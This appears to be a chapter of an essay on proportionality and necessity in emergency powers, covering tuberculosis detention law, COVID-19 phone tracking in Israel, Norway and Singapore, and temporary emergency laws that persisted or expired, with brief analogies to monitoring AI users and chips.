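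In *Greene v. Edwards* (1980), West Virginia's highest court considered the case of a man the state had confined under its tuberculosis statute as a danger to others. Nobody had told Greene that he could have a lawyer, and the judge appointed one late, then continued the hearing without giving the two time to talk. The state had followed the statute, but the court found that the statute had a "like rationale" to the law on committing the mentally ill, as quoted by the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel. Tuberculosis patients were therefore entitled to the same protections: written notice of the grounds and facts, a lawyer (free if necessary), the chance to attend the hearing and cross-examine witnesses, "clear, cogent, and convincing" proof, and a full transcript for appeal. The court did not free Greene, but gave the state time to hold a proper hearing.

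The question of what officials must prove came up in a case about a job. A Florida school board dismissed Gene Arline, a teacher, in 1979 after her tuberculosis relapsed for the third time in two years. She sued under a federal law against disability discrimination, and the board replied that it had acted because of the risk to others, not because of any disability. In *School Board of Nassau County v. Arline* (1987), the Supreme Court rejected that distinction by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that few aspects of a disability cause as much public fear as contagiousness, and that the law required an individual inquiry to replace fear with medical judgment. He took four factors from a brief by the American Medical Association:

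- the nature of the risk, meaning how the disease spreads
- its duration, meaning how long the person stays infectious
- its severity, meaning how much harm others could suffer
- the probability that the person will transmit the disease and cause harm

Judges should normally defer to public health officials' reasonable medical judgments on these points, then ask whether the employer could make an adjustment to let the person keep working. The Court sent Arline's case back because the trial judge had not even determined whether she was contagious when the board dismissed her. In dissent, Chief Justice William Rehnquist questioned whether Congress had clearly meant the law to cover contagion, but he proposed no alternative to the four factors.

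These questions are useful mainly because they separate severity from probability. A school board that thinks only about how terrible it would be for a child to be infected has answered the third question, about severity, and skipped the fourth, about probability. People who argue about catastrophic risks from AI can easily do the same.

In *City of Newark v. J.S.* (1993), the New Jersey judge, Goldman, combined the procedures from *Greene* with the test from *Arline*. J.S. was a homeless man with tuberculosis and HIV. When he tried to leave hospital that autumn while infectious, the city asked for an order to keep him there. Seven months earlier, he had left hospital in a taxi bound for a shelter, with an appointment at a clinic a bus ride away. He had no money for the bus because his benefit cheque was going to another hospital, and he missed the appointment and was labelled "non-compliant".

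The state's law dated from 1912 and gave almost no guidance on procedure. Goldman warned that a claim of disease, like a claim of national security, is a powerful argument that other branches of government seldom question. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that J.S. himself, and not merely people like him, posed a significant risk. The city met that standard, so it could hold J.S. until three sputum tests came back negative, but it had to justify any further confinement at a hearing three weeks later. Goldman refused to order J.S. to take his drugs, some of which were toxic and painful, though refusing them might prolong his isolation.

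Hospital was the least restrictive option because J.S. had nowhere else to go. Goldman thought isolation at home might have been enough if J.S. had had a private bedroom. Detaining him was probably the right decision on the day of the hearing, since in a shelter he would have exposed people with weak immune systems to his disease. But J.S. lost his liberty partly because he was poor. Goldman considered only the options the parties proposed, and nobody had proposed that the city rent J.S. a room. If a government never pays for gentler alternatives, it can always truthfully say that none exist, so judges ought to ask what it could reasonably have provided.

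### New York City's ladder of orders

After a rise in tuberculosis, New York City adopted rules in 1993 that let the health commissioner order patients to be examined, to complete treatment, to take their drugs while a health worker watched (directly observed therapy), or to stay in detention during treatment. The New Jersey Superior Court explained in J.S.'s case that the commissioner could threaten isolation only after a patient had disobeyed a less confining restriction. The city also needed a court's approval to hold anyone for more than 60 days, even if the patient had not asked for release.

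These rules set out increasingly restrictive steps. The intervention ladder described earlier ranks policies for a whole population, but officials in New York applied these steps to individual patients and needed a reason from a patient's own history to move to a more restrictive one.

In *The use of legal action in New York City to ensure treatment*, Gasner, Maw and colleagues (1999) reviewed the first two years, when the city issued orders to 304 of its more than 8,000 tuberculosis patients (fewer than 4%).

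| Order | Patients |
|---|---|
| Undergo an examination | 12 |
| Complete treatment | 3 |
| Take treatment under observation | 150 |
| Stay in detention during treatment | 139 |

The patients who received orders had typically been hospitalized three times for tuberculosis and had left once against medical advice. Excluding those who died or moved away, 96% of patients completed treatment, and another 2% were still being treated for drug-resistant disease.

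These results are excellent, but they do not show how much the orders contributed. The study had no comparison group, and its lead author, Rose Gasner, had directed the programme. Besides issuing orders, the city sent workers to find patients at home, at work and on park benches, according to California Healthline's *TUBERCULOSIS*. Since more than 96% of patients never received an order, treatment that people accepted voluntarily probably accounts for most of the success.

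The lengths of detention are harder to defend. The city held infectious patients for a median of three weeks and non-infectious patients for a median of 28 weeks. It detained the second group about nine times as long, though they posed no immediate danger, because it expected them to stop taking their drugs, relapse and perhaps spread a resistant strain. Their records gave some support for that forecast, and Gasner and colleagues found that detained patients were less likely than those under observation orders to accept observed treatment voluntarily. But observed treatment at home could also prevent a relapse, and the researchers found that it often worked even when compulsory. Six months in hospital passes the necessity test only if officials can show why observed treatment at home would fail for the patient being detained.

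Other US authorities have accepted the same reasoning. According to LexPlug's *In Re Washington*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a non-infectious patient who fails to follow treatment may be confined in jail if the jail gives proper care and no less restrictive place exists.

### Individual evidence and categories

If New York had detained every homeless patient, it would have done so unnecessarily for at least 83% of them, because only 17% needed an order of any kind. Among patients who had been in prison, the group with the highest rate, 38% needed one. Homelessness predicted trouble with treatment, but far too weakly to justify confining anyone on that basis.

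An individual assessment protects people only if officials act on it. In June 2026 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a woman exposed to hantavirus on a cruise ship to stay in federal quarantine. McPhillips (2026) reported in *RFK Jr. orders cruise passenger held in quarantine despite CDC recommendation* that a federal health expert had cleared her to go home to Florida. Reuters reported in *Kennedy orders American exposed to hantavirus to stay quarantined against her will* (2026) that she was one of 18 Americans quarantined after the outbreak. Under the approach in *Arline*, an official who overrules the medical assessment should have to point to something about her exposure or health that the expert missed.

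Evidence about a disease can also change. Goldman made J.S.'s release depend on sputum tests. Shah, Dansky and colleagues (2024), in *National Tuberculosis Coalition of America Guidelines for Respiratory Isolation and Restrictions*, advise that most patients are unlikely to infect others after five days of effective treatment, and that sputum results during treatment are not a reliable guide to whether a patient is infectious. They recommend reviewing any restrictions at least weekly and seeking expert advice if they last beyond 14 days. Their guidelines do not cover hospitals or homeless shelters and allow exceptions for drug-resistant disease, so J.S. might still have had to wait for release. But for many other patients, a period of isolation that was reasonable in 1993 would now be excessive.

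Judging each person separately is not always practical. New York could examine the histories of 139 people, but no court could hold ten thousand hearings in the first week of an epidemic. Quarantine, strictly speaking, applies to healthy people who may have been exposed, and officials often cannot yet tell which of them will fall ill. The editors who put Goldman's opinion online at Louisiana State University called it "aberrant" for treating tuberculosis quarantine like commitment for mental illness. Their criticism is reasonable for fast epidemics, where officials may have to act on exposure alone, but the city had known J.S. for months and had plenty of time to hear his case.

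The tuberculosis cases are a good guide to AI oversight measures against one customer or user whose conduct has already raised suspicion, but they offer much less support for monitoring everyone to find such people.

### When harm is fast

Trying less restrictive measures first takes time, and a dangerous person may do harm before officials reach the stricter ones. In May 2007 Andrew Speaker, an American with tuberculosis, flew to Greece for his wedding against medical advice. Mandavilli recounts in *Fighting drug-resistant TB in New York City* that officials reached him in Rome, told him his disease was extensively drug-resistant and asked him to stay there. He flew to Montreal by way of Prague and drove to New York, where he received a federal isolation order, the first in 44 years. Advice and a request had both failed to keep him from flying with other passengers.

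The same worry arose in South Africa, where tuberculosis strains that resist most drugs were spreading. Singh and colleagues (2007), in *XDR-TB in South Africa*, cited *Enhorn* but argued that forced isolation could be proportionate because the risk was extreme and gentler measures might not be enough. Andrews, Basu and colleagues (2007), in a reply also titled *XDR-TB in South Africa*, pointed out that more than 70 patients were waiting for a bed at the main hospital treating drug-resistant tuberculosis in KwaZulu-Natal. Debating forced isolation made little sense while the hospital could not admit the patients already waiting.

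Singh and colleagues were right that the last-resort test does not require officials to try every gentler measure first. The European judges required officials to have "considered" the alternatives and found them insufficient, which can be done in an afternoon if the facts are clear. Sweden lost because it could not show that it had considered them, despite having had years to do so.

Some US states also allow emergency detention before a hearing. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collected examples in its *Menu of Suggested Provisions For State Tuberculosis Prevention and Control Laws*. In California, a health officer may detain a patient without a court order, but if the patient asks for release, the officer must apply to a court within 72 hours and generally cannot continue the detention beyond five business days without an order. In Florida, the State Health Officer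 can order a hold of up to 72 hours at a health worker's request, pending a hearing. A Florida judge can also order an emergency hold of up to five days, but must first find that the health department has no reasonable alternative and is likely to win at the full hearing. In New Jersey, if a patient with suspected or confirmed drug-resistant tuberculosis may be infectious and threatens to ignore precautions, the health officer must order temporary commitment immediately instead of trying isolation first.

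An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by letting a cloud company suspend a suspicious customer at once and giving the customer a hearing within days. A wrongly suspended customer would lose some work and money, a much smaller burden than a week in a locked ward, so weaker evidence could justify the first step. But even immediate suspension comes too late if the harm happens before anyone becomes suspicious, which strengthens the case for monitoring customers in advance.

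## Tracking phones during the pandemic

In 2020 several governments monitored whole populations in advance, using mobile phones to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. People can pass on the virus before they feel ill, so a warning is useful only if it arrives within a day or two. Israel, Norway and Singapore all wanted to warn contacts quickly but collected very different data, which makes their systems a good test of necessity.

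### Israel's security service

The Israel Security Agency, or Shin Bet, exists mainly to prevent terrorism and espionage. For nearly two decades, phone companies had supplied it with records of calls and locations, though not the content of conversations. *The Collapsed Bridge Loan* (Cahane, 2021) reports that the public learned of the resulting database, known as "the Tool", only after the agency began using it to trace infections around 8 March 2020. A week later, the government issued emergency regulations to authorise this use.

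The health ministry sent the agency each new patient's name, identity number and phone number. The agency reconstructed the patient's movements over the previous 14 days and identified everyone who had spent more than 15 minutes nearby. The ministry then texted those people to isolate at home. The system covered every mobile phone, and nobody could opt out.

Civil rights groups and the journalists' union challenged the tracking. When the Supreme Court of Israel decided *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), the government was relying on a clause that let the agency do extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests". Esther Hayut, the court's president, held that the clause covered a health crisis only if the danger was severe and imminent and left no time to develop better alternatives. The outbreak met that test in March. By late April the Knesset, Israel's parliament, had had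 several weeks to debate it, so the government needed a temporary statute to continue the tracking.

Under this reasoning, urgency becomes a weaker justification each week. The health ministry's evidence showed why a limit of this kind was necessary. Officials had told a Knesset committee that they would need the tracking for as long as contacts had to isolate, and even more once other restrictions eased. By that argument, the need would have continued whether the epidemic worsened or improved.

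Hayut commented on proportionality, though she did not have to rule on it. She considered the intrusion especially severe because a security service was tracking people who meant the state no harm, without their consent and largely in secret. She expected a serious effort to find a transparent, voluntary alternative. Her deputy, Hanan Melcer, wanted any new statute to bar the use of the data in criminal investigations. Justice Noam Sohlberg was less troubled, because phones already share location data widely. But the state, unlike a phone company, can use that data to order people to stay at home for two weeks.

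### What the tracking found

In July 2020 the Knesset passed a temporary law that let the government authorise tracking for renewable periods of up to 21 days, provided there was no suitable alternative. Israel's State Comptroller, the national auditor, then examined the results in *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies*. By 3 August the security service had identified 499,577 contacts of 43,250 patients, and 17,719 of those contacts (about 3.5%) had tested positive. The rate later rose to 4.6%, or 7.3% by the health ministry's way of counting. Among contacts whom investigators found by interviewing patients, the rate was about 24%.

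The other 96% of messages were not necessarily mistakes, since many people who meet an infected person do not catch the virus. The comparison probably also favors the interviews, because patients readily name the people they live with, who are the most likely to catch it. The agency could find people whom a patient could not name, and it located almost 30% of all confirmed patients. But for each infected contact it found, it flagged about 27 people who never tested positive.

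In Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021), the legal scholar Tamar Hostovsky Brandes reports that about 40% of those messages turned out "upon examination" to be unjustified. For example, the Tool had flagged people on different floors of the same building. If officials examined only the messages that people disputed, the error rate for all messages would have been lower than 40%.

The health ministry's voluntary app was doing badly. In August 2020 it had about 900,000 users in a country with some 5.6 million smartphones, and in one week more people removed it than installed it. The government could fairly say that the app was no substitute for the security service's tracking, but people whom the service was already tracking had little reason to install it.

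### The 2021 ruling and Omicron

On 1 March 2021 the court ruled again and ended the government's power to authorise tracking without limits. The vote was six to one, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva. The judges left the law in place but found that the government had applied it disproportionately. Hayut said that ministers had kept renewing the power without clear criteria and had ignored the expansion of human contact tracing, the possibility of using civilian technology and the progress of vaccination. From 14 March the agency could track only patients who would not cooperate with contact tracers.

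That restriction exempted almost everyone from tracking. In *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021), the State Comptroller of Israel counted about 4,500 uncooperative people among 720,000 confirmed cases, or 0.6%. The ruling also let the agency track people who said they had met nobody, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen, but by then only about 1% of interviews ended without a named contact.

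The case for relying on interviews was good but not overwhelming. Israel had up to about 3,000 interviewers, who completed at least 95% of investigations when there were no more than 3,000 new cases a day, but only 89% at the height of the January wave. Investigations typically began 5 to 12 hours after a positive test, while the target was two hours. AFP reported that Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, called the ruling a crime against Israelis' health and wrote that the tracking had saved 500 lives.

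The ruling was less bold than it looks. It largely held ministers to a restriction that a ministerial committee had promised in December, and, according to The Jerusalem Post, the security service's share of the tracing had already fallen from 40–60% to 10%.

The safeguards in the July law had done little by themselves. Hostovsky Brandes notes in Verfassungsblog that the government renewed the authorisation more or less automatically. It also invested too little in alternatives, and she thinks having the Tool made it less motivated to develop them. As with J.S. in Newark, a less intrusive option was missing partly because the government had not paid for one.

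A Knesset committee voted against further tracking in late March, and the law expired in July. But Reuters reported that the government authorised the Tool again on 27 November 2021, this time for the new Omicron variant. The emergency regulations covered only people with confirmed or suspected Omicron, reached back seven days instead of 14, and expired after five days. The court upheld them as proportionate because they were short and narrow. The judges relied partly on classified data to decide whether the tracking worked. The challengers never saw that data, so nobody outside the government could contest the evidence on suitability. The government let the regulations lapse on the night of the ruling. It cited professional reasons, but Cahane thinks that opposition in the Knesset had deterred it from seeking a new law.

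Israel ended its phone tracking twice, although Mamulashvili, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center, argues that temporary surveillance measures almost never disappear. The next section describes emergency powers that did become permanent. In Israel, the database remained, and so did the government's habit of using it. Weeks before Omicron appeared, the government used the Tool in an exercise that simulated a new variant.

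### Norway's first app

Norway launched an app called Smittestopp ("infection stop") on 16 April 2020. Installing it was voluntary, but it recorded users' GPS positions and Bluetooth contacts and uploaded both to a central store. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health wanted the data to warn contacts and to study how the population moved. Users could not agree to one use without the other.

*COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (Lintvedt, 2021) shows that the institute collected far more data than it could use. The app took data from users all over the country, but the institute was testing alerts in only three municipalities. In three weeks the app gathered 9 billion GPS positions that the institute had no system to analyse. The institute had finished its privacy assessment three days before the launch, and in it addressed the right to private life in a few words, stating that the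 benefits to society outweighed it.

In June the Norwegian Data Protection Authority announced that it intended to ban the processing of this data. Its statement, which the European Data Protection Board published as the EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020), gave several reasons:

- The institute had not shown that it needed GPS data, and the European board recommended Bluetooth alone.
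- Only about 14% of people aged 16 and over used the app.
- Infection was so rare that the institute could not check whether alerts reached the right people.
- Users had to accept both purposes together.

The institute deleted the data but disagreed with the decision. In a statement (NIPH, 2020), director-general Camilla Stoltenberg warned that Norway would be less prepared for the next outbreak. She added that data from the app had already shown that, from around 10 May, people were keeping less distance from each other.

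Stoltenberg had a point about preparedness, because officials cannot prove that an alert system works when hardly anyone is infected, and they may have no time to build one if they wait for an outbreak. But the institute could have tested alerts in the three municipalities without tracking the rest of the country, so the need to experiment justified a pilot but not nationwide tracking.

### Exposure notification

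Norway replaced the app in December 2020 with a second one, also called Smittestopp. The new app used exposure notification, a system that Apple and Google developed to warn contacts without telling the authorities who they were.

1. Each phone creates a secret random key every day. From this key it generates short codes, which it broadcasts over Bluetooth and changes every 10 to 20 minutes so that nobody can easily follow the phone.
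2. Other phones nearby store the codes they receive, with the time and the strength of the signal. These records stay on the phone, which deletes them after about two weeks.
3. A user who tests positive can choose to upload the daily keys from the days when they may have been infectious. The upload does not include the codes that the user's phone has received from others.
4. A server makes these keys available to every phone that has the app. Each phone uses them to recreate the infected user's codes and looks for matches in its own records.
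5. If the signal was strong enough for long enough, the phone displays a warning. The health authority does not learn who received it.

Equinor's *The new and improved Smittestopp* compares this to a raffle, where the organiser can read out the winning numbers without knowing who holds the tickets.

In the third step, somebody must check that the user really tested positive, or pranksters could send false warnings. In Norway, the user logged in with a national identity number, and the app collected proof of the result from the register of infectious diseases. That login could have linked a named patient to the uploaded keys. *Improved privacy in the norwegian contact tracing app* (Silde, 2021) describes the solution, in which the app receives a digital token as proof of the test and converts it into a different valid token before passing it on. The server can then confirm that the upload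 comes from someone with a positive test without learning who it is. Engineers who want to monitor AI chips without exposing what the chips are computing face a similar problem.

| System | What it recorded | Who could identify a person's contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Tool | Locations of all mobile phones | Security service and health ministry |
| First Smittestopp | GPS positions and Bluetooth contacts of users | Health institute |
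| TraceTogether (Singapore) | Bluetooth contacts of users | Health ministry, after a patient shared the records |
| Exposure notification | Random codes from nearby phones | No public authority |

Norway's second app was clearly a less restrictive means of warning contacts than its first. It could send the same warning without GPS or a central record of who had met whom.

### Did it work?

A serious disadvantage of exposure notification is that both people need the app. If a fraction *p* of the population uses it and people mix at random, it can detect only *p*² of contacts, which is about 2% when 14% of people use it and about 8% when 28% do. The infected person must then decide to send a warning. By late 2021, only 5,664 of the 210,239 people with registered infections in Norway had done so, and Lintvedt calls the second app "harmless, but probably useless". NIPH found in tests that it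 could detect 93% of close contacts, but only if all of them used it.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from England and Wales, where the health service's app used the same Apple and Google system. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) covers the period from the app's launch in late September 2020 to the end of that year. About 16.5 million people, or 28% of the population, used the app regularly, and it sent around 1.7 million warnings.

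The researchers estimated the app's effect in two ways. They first modelled how many further cases quarantine would have prevented, using the number of people warned and the share who later tested positive (about 6%). This gave an estimate of 284,000 cases averted, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000 depending on the assumptions. They also compared similar neighbouring areas with different levels of app use, which gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted, with a 95% confidence interval of 317,000 to 914,000.

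Both methods have weaknesses. The model depends on how many people stayed at home after a warning, which nobody observed directly. In the comparison between areas, some of the app's apparent effect may come from the caution of the people who installed it, although matching similar neighbouring areas reduces this problem. The lower estimate seems safer to rely on, and even the bottom of its range is a large number of cases for a voluntary app that kept no central record of contacts.

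The 6% figure is also a little higher than the 3.5–4.6% that Israel's agency reported. The comparison is rough because the countries tested people differently, but it gives no reason to think that the more intrusive system was better at identifying people at risk. Israel's system had the advantage that it reached more people. A government that could not persuade enough people to install an app could therefore still argue that compulsory tracking found infections that a voluntary system would miss. If so, the app would not be an equally effective alternative.

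### Less information for health officials

Exposure notification gave health officials much less information than the systems it replaced. Officials could not call the people who received a warning, look for clusters of infection or easily tell whether the app was working. NIPH acknowledged this when it chose the system, reporting that other countries' biggest concern was how hard it was to know whether their apps worked.

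Officials can warn people who may have caught the virus without knowing who they are. They do need data to map the epidemic, but that is a separate aim, and they should have to justify the extra collection separately. Norway's parliament reached much the same conclusion in June 2020, when it demanded that any new version of the country's contact-tracing app separate the two purposes.

Officials can also learn a good deal from totals. Under NIPH's *Privacy policy*, the institute could count how many people used the second app and how many sent warnings. Norway had been modelling movements with data from mobile operators since February 2020. The study of England and Wales shows that researchers can use counts of warnings and differences between areas to estimate a benefit, without a list of who met whom.

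Norway did lose some information, however, and may have given up more than it had to. Norwegian law already requires infected people to name their close contacts to tracers, so it would have allowed an app that helped them do this. Iceland's app let users who tested positive choose to upload their contacts to the tracing team. Lintvedt thinks Norway's designers applied data protection so strictly that the app lost most of its value, but she also doubts the public would have accepted anything more intrusive after the first app. An overly intrusive measure can therefore make a later, milder one less effective.

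### Singapore's promise

Singapore's TraceTogether used a phone app or a small wearable token. Like exposure notification, it relied on Bluetooth, and it kept encrypted records on the device for 25 days. But the health ministry held the key that linked the codes to people. When a patient handed over the records, officials could identify the contacts and call them. *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from the communications ministry (MDDI), credits TraceTogether and other digital tools with cutting the average contact-tracing time from four days to less than one and a half.

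In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister responsible, said that TraceTogether data would be used "purely for contact tracing. Period." (Vulcan Post, 2021). The government later made 70% participation a condition for easing restrictions. Singh (2021), the leader of the opposition, said that Singapore had reportedly reached that level on 21 December. On 4 January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). *Singapore Passes Law to Use Covid Tracing for Criminal Probes* (Bloomberg, 2021) reports that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation.

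This is a clear case of function creep, and it happened without a redesign of the system or a new law. Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code lets the police demand any data for an investigation, and a minister's promise could not override it. The minister, Balakrishnan, admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that he had not thought of the code when he made the promise. Police could make the same kind of demand for any database of chatbot conversations that a company keeps for safety monitoring, unless the law forbade it.

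Balakrishnan argued that the police can also obtain bank and phone records, and that it would be unreasonable to put any data beyond their reach when lives are at stake. That is a reasonable argument about murder, but many Singaporeans joined TraceTogether after hearing a promise that the police would never see their data, which is not why people open bank accounts. In the speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill*, Lim (2021), an opposition member of parliament, argued that the government could have avoided the uproar by being clear from the start.

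The government acknowledged its error and introduced a law on 1 February, which parliament passed the next day. The law limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape, and overrode any other statute. An official who misused the data could face a fine of up to $20,000, two years in prison, or both. The police got less access than they had claimed in January but more than Balakrishnan had promised in June. In Israel, Melcer proposed that the statute authorising collection also ban the use of the data in criminal cases, which would have settled the limits on police use before anyone handed over data.

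The disclosure did not visibly reduce participation, which the government put at 78% on 5 January and above 80% on 1 February. But these figures count people who had downloaded the app or collected a token, so they would still include anyone who had switched the app off or left the token at home.

Exposure notification would have protected users better than either the promise or the law. Police who seized a phone would have found mostly random codes, which they could not have traced to anyone without keys from other people's phones. Singapore's legislature could have relaxed the legal limit as quickly as it adopted it, but police still could not have obtained records that nobody held. The law also required agencies to delete the personal data they had collected, but it tied that duty to the end of the pandemic rather than a fixed date.

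## Temporary emergency laws that stayed in force

Unlike Singapore's deletion rule, many emergency laws have a sunset clause, which sets a fixed end date. Critics say these clauses mean little because governments renew temporary powers until everyone treats them as permanent. Several British, French and American laws support that claim, but they are well known largely because they lasted, so a fair test also has to include the emergency powers that ended on time.

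### One year in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Special Powers Act in April 1922, amid violence over the partition of Ireland. The Act let the minister of home affairs impose curfews, ban meetings, seize buildings and forbid inquests, and he could delegate any of these powers to a police officer. Courts could order whipping for some offences. Doing anything "calculated to be prejudicial" to peace or order was an offence, even if no regulation mentioned it.

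The *Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act (Northern Ireland), 1922*, reproduced in the online archive CAIN, contains two safeguards. It required officials to interfere with ordinary life as little as the situation allowed, which is close to a modern necessity test. It was also to last "for one year and no longer, unless Parliament otherwise determines".

Parliament renewed the Act every year until 1928. It then renewed it for five years, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1972), the record of debates at Westminster. A law of 1933 kept the Act in force until parliament decided to end it, so the government no longer needed a vote to keep its powers.

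Northern Ireland's parliament made the Special Powers Act permanent in 1933, long after the fighting of 1922 had ended. The political scientist John Whyte, cited in Wikipedia's *Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act (Northern Ireland) 1922*, linked the change to nationalist MPs, who had boycotted the parliament but began to take their seats in 1925. Annual renewal gave them a regular chance to attack the Act, and the change removed it. They could not have won the vote, because the Ulster Unionist Party won every election to that parliament. The historian Moore (2022) describes how the authorities applied the Act disproportionately to the nationalist minority. The government used it for mass internment as late as 1971, and Westminster repealed it only in 1973, replacing it with another emergency law.

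Of these cases, this one is the strongest evidence against sunset clauses. The law stayed in force after the danger had faded. The renewal votes took place on schedule, but the people the law burdened never had enough seats to affect the result.

### Britain's temporary terrorism laws

On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, admitted that its powers were draconian. Police could hold a suspect for two days, and Jenkins could add another five without asking a judge. He could also expel people, including British citizens, from Great Britain to Northern Ireland.

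The Act was to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it, passed new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and replaced it in 2000 with a permanent law, the Terrorism Act.

However, the Irish Republican Army was still bombing English cities in the 1990s, so the original reason for the Act still applied for most of that time. In the renewal debates, Parliament focused on whether terrorism continued, which it plainly did. It spent much less time on whether seven-day detention helped, though police released without charge most of the people they held under the Act. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that suspects had a right to see a judge sooner. The government kept the power by formally suspending that right, on the ground that the emergency in Northern Ireland continued.

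The permanent law was in some ways milder than the temporary one. It required a judge to approve any detention beyond 48 hours, and ministers had already let the power to expel people lapse in 1998. But it was much broader, since it covered terrorism of every kind.

Parliament went back to temporary powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, passing a law that allowed the government to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. The detention power expired after 15 months unless renewed, but Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020) reports that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 renewal debate, one of them the minister proposing it. In December 2004 the Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory, partly because the government was managing the threat from British suspects without it. Parliament let the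 power lapse the next year and replaced it with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and contacts. Only 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the control order powers.

### France from 2015 to 2021

Attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night. It was supposed to last 12 days, but Parliament extended it six times, and it ended on 1 November 2017.

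The emergency let officials order house searches and confine people to their homes without a judge's approval. French members of parliament monitored the results closely, so the figures are unusually good. In roughly the first year, police carried out about 4,300 searches, which led to 61 terrorism-related cases. Only 20 of these concerned suspected membership of a terrorist group, and most of the others were about statements praising terrorism. About one search in 70 therefore led to a terrorism-related case, and about one in 200 led to a case of suspected membership.

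Those figures understate the benefit if the searches disrupted plots or produced intelligence without leading to a prosecution. But the benefit probably shrank quickly. Police made about three-quarters of the first year's searches in the first three months, when they could still surprise people. In January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led parliament's monitoring, said most of the usefulness had already passed. Parliament extended the emergency five more times after that.

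Officials also used the powers for other purposes. Before the Paris climate summit in late 2015, they confined about two dozen environmental activists to their homes, arguing that police were too busy with terrorism to deal with violent protests. According to Johnson (2026) in *Permanent Emergency*, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, announced that the most demanding scrutiny would apply, but judges used a lower standard for nearly half the measures.

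Just before the emergency expired, parliament moved several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials could still close places of worship, set up security zones and restrict a suspect's movements. Police could still carry out searches, but they now needed a judge's permission and made far fewer. The new powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament postponed that date and then made them permanent in July 2021.

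### National emergencies in the United States

An American president who declares a national emergency gains access to more than 130 special powers, according to Protect Democracy's *Presidential emergency powers, explained* (2024). In the early 1970s, four declarations were still in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to end them and prevent the same thing from happening again.

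The Act has two main safeguards. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress could originally end one at any time by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court removed the second safeguard by ruling that Congress cannot make legally binding decisions without presenting them to the president. A president can now veto a resolution that ends an emergency, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) calls that majority "effectively insurmountable". In 2019 both houses voted to end an emergency that President Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto.

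The oldest US emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Ronald Reagan and all his successors have renewed the emergency every year (Little, 2025). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year on 3 November, on the grounds that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the January 1981 agreements that freed the hostages. The emergency therefore now helps to administer the settlement of the crisis that caused it. There may be good reasons to keep the legal powers it provides, but Congress could have put them in an ordinary statute at any time in the past 45 years.

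The US Supreme Court limited the use of emergency powers on 20 February 2026, ruling 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). Trump had relied on the act to impose tariffs after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. According to the American Society of International Law, the tariffs included a baseline of 10% on imports from all trading partners and reached 145% on some Chinese goods.

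The ruling covered what a president may do in an emergency, not whether an emergency exists, which courts often refuse to consider because they regard it as a political question. Trump ended the tariffs but renewed the trade-deficit emergency a month later, so he can still use it to exercise any other power the statute does grant.

### Powers that ended

The UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 is a counterexample. Most of its provisions were to expire after two years, though ministers could extend them by six months. MPs had to review the temporary provisions every six months, but the reviews were weak because MPs could only accept or reject the provisions as a whole. They accepted them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. Even so, the government dropped some powers early, and nearly all the rest expired in March 2022, with a few lasting six months longer.

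That success was limited, because ministers ordered England's lockdowns mainly under a permanent public health law from 1984, which the sunset clause did not cover. Scotland gave its own coronavirus law a limit of 18 months that was meant to be absolute, then passed another law to extend it. A legislature can always do this, because its own sunset clauses do not bind it.

Canada's parliament let some counterterrorism powers expire in 2007. The powers allowed police to arrest people to prevent an attack and to compel witnesses to answer questions before a judge. The Liberals had introduced them in 2001 with an expiry date about five years later. By then the Liberals were in opposition, and they helped defeat the Conservative government's attempt to extend the powers for three years. The police had hardly used the powers, which made them easier to give up. Parliament brought them back in 2013.

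A change of government also helped end a temporary power in Britain. In 2006 Parliament let police hold terrorism suspects for up to 28 days without charge, but the power had to be renewed each year. The coalition that took office in 2010 renewed it once, for six months, and then let the limit fall to 14 days.

According to Prospect, Britain's laws between 1689 and 1777 suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, lasted five months on average. In the United States, the Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired on the last day of John Adams's presidency.

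### How often emergencies end

Counting only famous laws overstates how often temporary emergency powers stay in force, because powers that lapse within months get little attention. An unbiased count needs a list of every emergency, including those that ended quickly. The US comes close to having one, because each declaration under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 is a public document.

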